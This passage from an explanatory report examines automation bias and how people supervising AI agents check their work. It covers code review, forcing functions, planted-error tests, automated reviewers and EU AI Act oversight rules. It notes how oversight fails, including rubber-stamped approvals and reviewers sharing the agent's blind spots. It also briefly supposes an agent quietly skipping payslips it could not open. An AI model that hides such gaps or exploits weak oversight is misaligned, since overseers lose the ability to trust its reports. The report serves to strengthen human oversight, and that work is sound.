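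The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, even though this pattern looks like reflexively clicking "yes" to a permission prompt. After an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to make a bug fix than to add a new feature.

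This is the best evidence here that checking less can be reasonable. If reviews with written comments had been catching many serious faults, the share of reversals should have risen as those reviews became rarer, but it did not. Perhaps the reviews had never caught many such faults, or perhaps the automated reviewers caught the same ones. Either way, having fewer reviews with written comments seems to have done the company little harm in the short run.

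He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out problems that develop more slowly, because many defects never lead to a reversal and reversals don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. The number of reversals per developer did go up, but more slowly than the number of changes. Developers can reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, so a company that checks less closely may find fewer faults even if there are more of them.

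The study also concerns bad code changes, which a company can often undo the next morning. Other mistakes, such as leaking a password, are permanent. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable. The company's experience therefore supports lighter human review of code that automated tools also check and developers can reverse, but it doesn't support approving an agent's commands without reading them.

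### Does the same happen outside programming?

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February data, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Most of the evidence about people who supervise agents therefore comes from programmers, who, unusually, can run a program and see at once whether it works.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, on solving puzzles with AI help. The puzzles came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

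Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that when an AI's reasoning was faulty, participants accepted it 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or deliberation.

Time pressure and incentives changed how well people did overall, but wrong answers from the AI lowered their accuracy under all of these conditions. Shaw and Nave also found that surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more, who enjoyed effortful thinking less, and who had lower fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems).

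These results make some of the developers' reasons look incomplete. Anyone can check the price of the ball with simple arithmetic, so opaque prompts can't explain why people accepted wrong answers. The participants also hadn't spent months growing used to a reliable agent. Many seem to have deferred from the start, like the testers who missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. But the puzzles exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they are designed to mislead and some participants would have given the tempting answer without any help. Those participants may have accepted it from an AI because they made the same mistake, not because they decided to stop thinking.

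The loan officer differs from both groups. She can read the income directly from a payslip, which is easier than judging what a command will do. But if she skips the check, she may not discover a mistake until the borrower defaults two years later, whereas a programmer's test may fail within minutes. None of these studies followed people in a job like hers for long enough to show which difference matters more. The bank could find out by slipping a few wrong incomes into her files, much as Anthropic's vendor did with the commands.

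## What makes people check where it matters?

If the bank slips wrong incomes into the officer's files, it will learn how many she misses, but not how to make her miss fewer. Holding her to account for accuracy might help, as it did with students in a flight simulator. The bank could also delay the agent's answer, train her on the agent's mistakes, give her fewer things to approve, or have somebody else check.

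### Thinking before the answer appears

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design feature that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether such features also help people who work with AI.

In the experiment, 199 people in the US saw photographs of meals and had to replace each meal's highest-carbohydrate ingredient with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. In one of the three forcing designs, participants had to choose first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion. In the other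 two, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without any AI. Forcing made no significant difference to their score across all meals. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time without forcing and 67 per cent with it. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people following the AI less, whether it was right or wrong.

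The paper is also often cited for finding that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This claim rests on correlations, in which people who liked or trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. When asked whether they would like to use the designs often, participants gave the forcing designs an average of 3.62 out of 5 and the simpler designs 3.78. The difference was not significant, though participants did find the forcing designs more complex.

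Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking on the full task, which was to choose both an ingredient to remove and a replacement. When the AI was wrong, these people's success rate rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while other people's rose from 3 to 6 per cent. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists forcing among the methods that work, but cites only one study for it. Experiments on reliance already have participants answer before seeing the AI's advice as standard practice, yet participants still accept a lot of wrong advice.

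Another kind of forcing gives users part of the explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the earlier maze experiments, since a fully marked path is easier to check than a partly marked one.

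Asking people to answer first can also bias the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Doctors scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85 per cent when they saw it first. The difference between the last two scores was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored 87 per cent alone, so doctors would usually gain by following it. The researchers did not plant errors to test whether doctors could resist bad advice.

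When the doctor went first, the AI received the doctor's answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A bank that wants an independent second opinion should therefore run its model before the officer enters her view, and hide the result until she has.

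### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that decision aids should stop recommending answers. In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the person chooses which options to consider, and the system gives evidence for and against each. A loan officer considering a loan to a café might see three years of punctual repayments as evidence for lending and a lease that ends in eight months as evidence against. With no recommendation to accept, she has to weigh the evidence herself.

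In a 2024 experiment, Thao Le, Miller and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions and relied on the model less when given this kind of evidence instead of a recommendation, though they were slightly more likely to reject the model when it was right. The results are encouraging, but the proposal needs to be tested with professionals doing their own work.

Everett and colleagues used part of this idea in their system. After the doctor and the AI had each analysed a case, the system produced a table of the possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. But the doctors also saw which diagnoses the AI favoured, so the trial can't show how they would have done with the evidence alone.

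Weighing evidence on forty files takes the officer much longer than reading forty scores. The system can also still steer her through its choice of evidence. If it lists five facts in favour of a loan and one against, she may count them instead of asking whether the one against matters more. The method doesn't help with a simple fact such as an applicant's income, which she can read on a payslip.

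### Practice with a system that fails

Someone who has only seen a system succeed has little reason to check it. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied 24 people running a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later looked up more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses. This did not fully protect them from following a wrong diagnosis.

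Telling people about automation bias can also help, but only with some errors. In a 2000 flight simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, participants who had been trained about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions from the automated aid but still missed events it failed to announce. A wrong instruction gives people something to question, but to notice an unannounced event they have to keep watching the instruments.

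General training in AI may do less. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. The course didn't prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

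Showing people a system's failures can also make them trust it too little. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, point out that failures, especially the first, can sharply reduce trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists a poor early impression of a system among the factors that make reliance less appropriate. An officer whose training consists mostly of the agent's mistakes may start rejecting correct figures. Her training should therefore include cases the agent handles well and teach her which kinds of payslip it misreads.

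The effect of training may also fade. If the agent records two incomes in every 1,000 incorrectly, an officer with forty files a day will come across an error about once every twelve or thirteen working days. If the bank planted one error a day and told her immediately whether she caught it, she would have a reason to keep looking. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The bank would have to remove every planted error before it affected a real decision.

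### Fewer and larger decisions

Suppose the agent asks for permission 12 times on each of 40 files. An officer who has an hour to review them can spend 7.5 seconds on each of the 480 requests. If she instead reviews one plan for the whole batch and then the 40 finished files, she can spend almost 90 seconds on the plan and on each file.

Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so people are at least willing to object to a plan. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend that agents recognise the points where a task could go in different directions and let the user choose there, instead of having the user supervise every step. Their position paper doesn't test the idea.

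People can overlook mistakes in a plan too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. Three plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

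People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered "what if", but not significantly less often than those who just clicked "Proceed". In one analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. The abstract's claim that this question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. Neither question made the work feel significantly more demanding. As with the meals, people's opinion of a design was a poor guide to whether it worked, since participants considered the "what if" question more helpful although it did worse.

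Everyone in this experiment reviewed a plan, so the experiment can't show whether reviewing plans catches more errors than approving steps. A plan also describes only what the agent intends to do. An officer could approve "compare each income with the payslip" and never learn that the agent skipped the payslips it couldn't open.

Reviewing the finished work can reveal such gaps if the work is easy enough to check. Wang and colleagues observe that coding agents' solutions to a standard set of problems are consistently longer than the reference solutions, which makes them harder to review. Passing a test is also weaker evidence if the same AI wrote both the code and the test, because both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. For the loan files, the agent could place each recorded income beside an image of the line it came from, so the officer could compare two numbers instead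 of searching a document.

Checking the result comes too late for a step that nobody can undo, such as sending a refusal letter or deleting a file. Those steps still need approval one at a time, and there should be few enough of them for the officer to read each request.

### Handing the check to someone else

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily make errors more likely to be caught. In the flight simulator experiment of 2000, pairs sharing the same aid were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. If two loan officers start from the agent's figure, they may both accept it. The check would be more independent if the second officer entered the income from the payslip without seeing the figure already on file, and software compared the two.

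Another AI system can also review an output and either block it or warn the person who has to decide. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 72 doctors trained to use AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for the advice on each case. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

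Doctors who saw these cues, a benchmark figure and a traffic light, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it showed doctors which advice to doubt, while a benchmark figure is the same for every case.

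Suppose 20 of the bank's 1,000 files contain a wrong income. An automated reviewer that flags 90 per cent of the wrong incomes and 5 per cent of the correct ones will flag 18 bad files and 49 good ones. The officer can then read 67 payslips carefully instead of glancing at 1,000. But if 15 of the 20 errors come from one payslip format that both the agent and the reviewer misread, the reviewer can flag at most five of the errors. The officer will probably look even less closely at the other 15, because the reviewer has passed them.

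The bank now has to decide whether to trust the reviewer. This is easier to settle than the original question, because the bank can plant errors in old files and so knows what the reviewer should find. If the bank plants 60 errors and the reviewer catches them all, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the reviewer misses no more than about 5 per cent of such errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the bank has to repeat the test when either system changes.

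A reviewer's supplier should therefore report how many errors the reviewer catches, how many false alarms it raises, and how often it fails on the same cases as the system it checks. The bank should also ask what the reviewer examines, since a reviewer that reads only the agent's notes can't detect that the agent never opened the payslip.

An independent auditor instead tests whether the bank's whole process works, for example by comparing a random sample of completed files with the original documents. The same questions apply to the audit: who pays the auditor, who chose the sample, and how many planted errors the audit would have found. Outside tests exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, but an auditor has little chance of exposing such a weakness when the vendor selects the cases and can withhold the results.

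### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act's Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
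- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article names as "automation bias"
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

For remote biometric identification, the article also requires in most cases that two competent people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

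The evidence is mixed on whether making staff "aware" through warnings and training gets them to check. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends statements of a model's limits, disclaimers and extra clicks, among other measures. But programmers already have to click to approve many of an agent's actions, and many seem to do so without reading. The Pakistani doctors had studied how to evaluate AI output and still followed bad advice. In the flight simulator experiment, however, training about automation bias reduced one type of error.

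Romeo and Conti cite the legal scholars Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the AI Act and the EU's data protection law do not adequately address automation bias. Romeo and Conti's own review of 35 studies found that putting more effort into verification reduces complacency. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A bank could therefore train its officers, give them a button to override the score, and still have them miss nine errors in ten.

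The article also places much of the duty on the provider, who can add a warning about automation bias. But only the bank can give the officer fewer files or stop penalising her for overrides. To check whether oversight works, a regulator could ask the bank for the results of tests with planted errors, as well as its training records.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Result in tests | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
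|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying the AI's answer | Right choices when the AI was wrong rose from 8% to 27%, with no overall gain | Time on every case, and some good advice rejected | One experiment with 199 lay people; no benefit in another with 373 |
| Evidence for and against each option | More accurate decisions than with a recommendation | Slower decisions, and slightly more under-reliance | Early |
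| Practice with failures | More checking, but people could still follow wrong advice | Training time, and a risk of too much distrust | A small laboratory experiment |
| Questions about a plan | No significant fall in over-reliance compared with no question | Little extra effort reported | One experiment with 214 people, with conflicting analyses |
| A second person with the same aid | No fewer errors than one person alone | Another person's time | One simulator experiment |
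| Warnings based on other models' ratings | Scores 7.6 points higher | Building and testing the reviewer | One trial with 72 doctors, which combined two cues |

The results come from different tasks and measures, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. Warnings about particular cases look the most promising for the bank, because they direct the officer's limited time to the files most likely to be wrong and the trial tested them on professionals. But their usefulness depends on the quality of the system that produces them, and one trial is limited evidence for designing a lending process.

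The choice of files matters a lot when the model's answer is delayed. Suppose loan officers reacted to a 30-second wait as Buçinca and colleagues' participants reacted to forcing. They would catch 19 percentage points more of the model's errors but accept 5 points fewer of its correct scores. As before, each missed error costs $1,000, each wrongly rejected customer costs $300, and the model is wrong about 8 per cent of self-employed applicants and 0.5 per cent of salaried ones. Each wait costs 40 cents of the officer's time.

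For a self-employed applicant, the bank would gain $15.20 by catching more errors and lose $13.80 by rejecting good scores, leaving about $1 after the cost of the wait. For a salaried applicant, it would gain 95 cents and lose almost $15. Evidence from meals is a poor guide to loans, and the 5-point fall is only an estimate, but the same delay could easily pay for itself with self-employed applicants and lose money with salaried ones.
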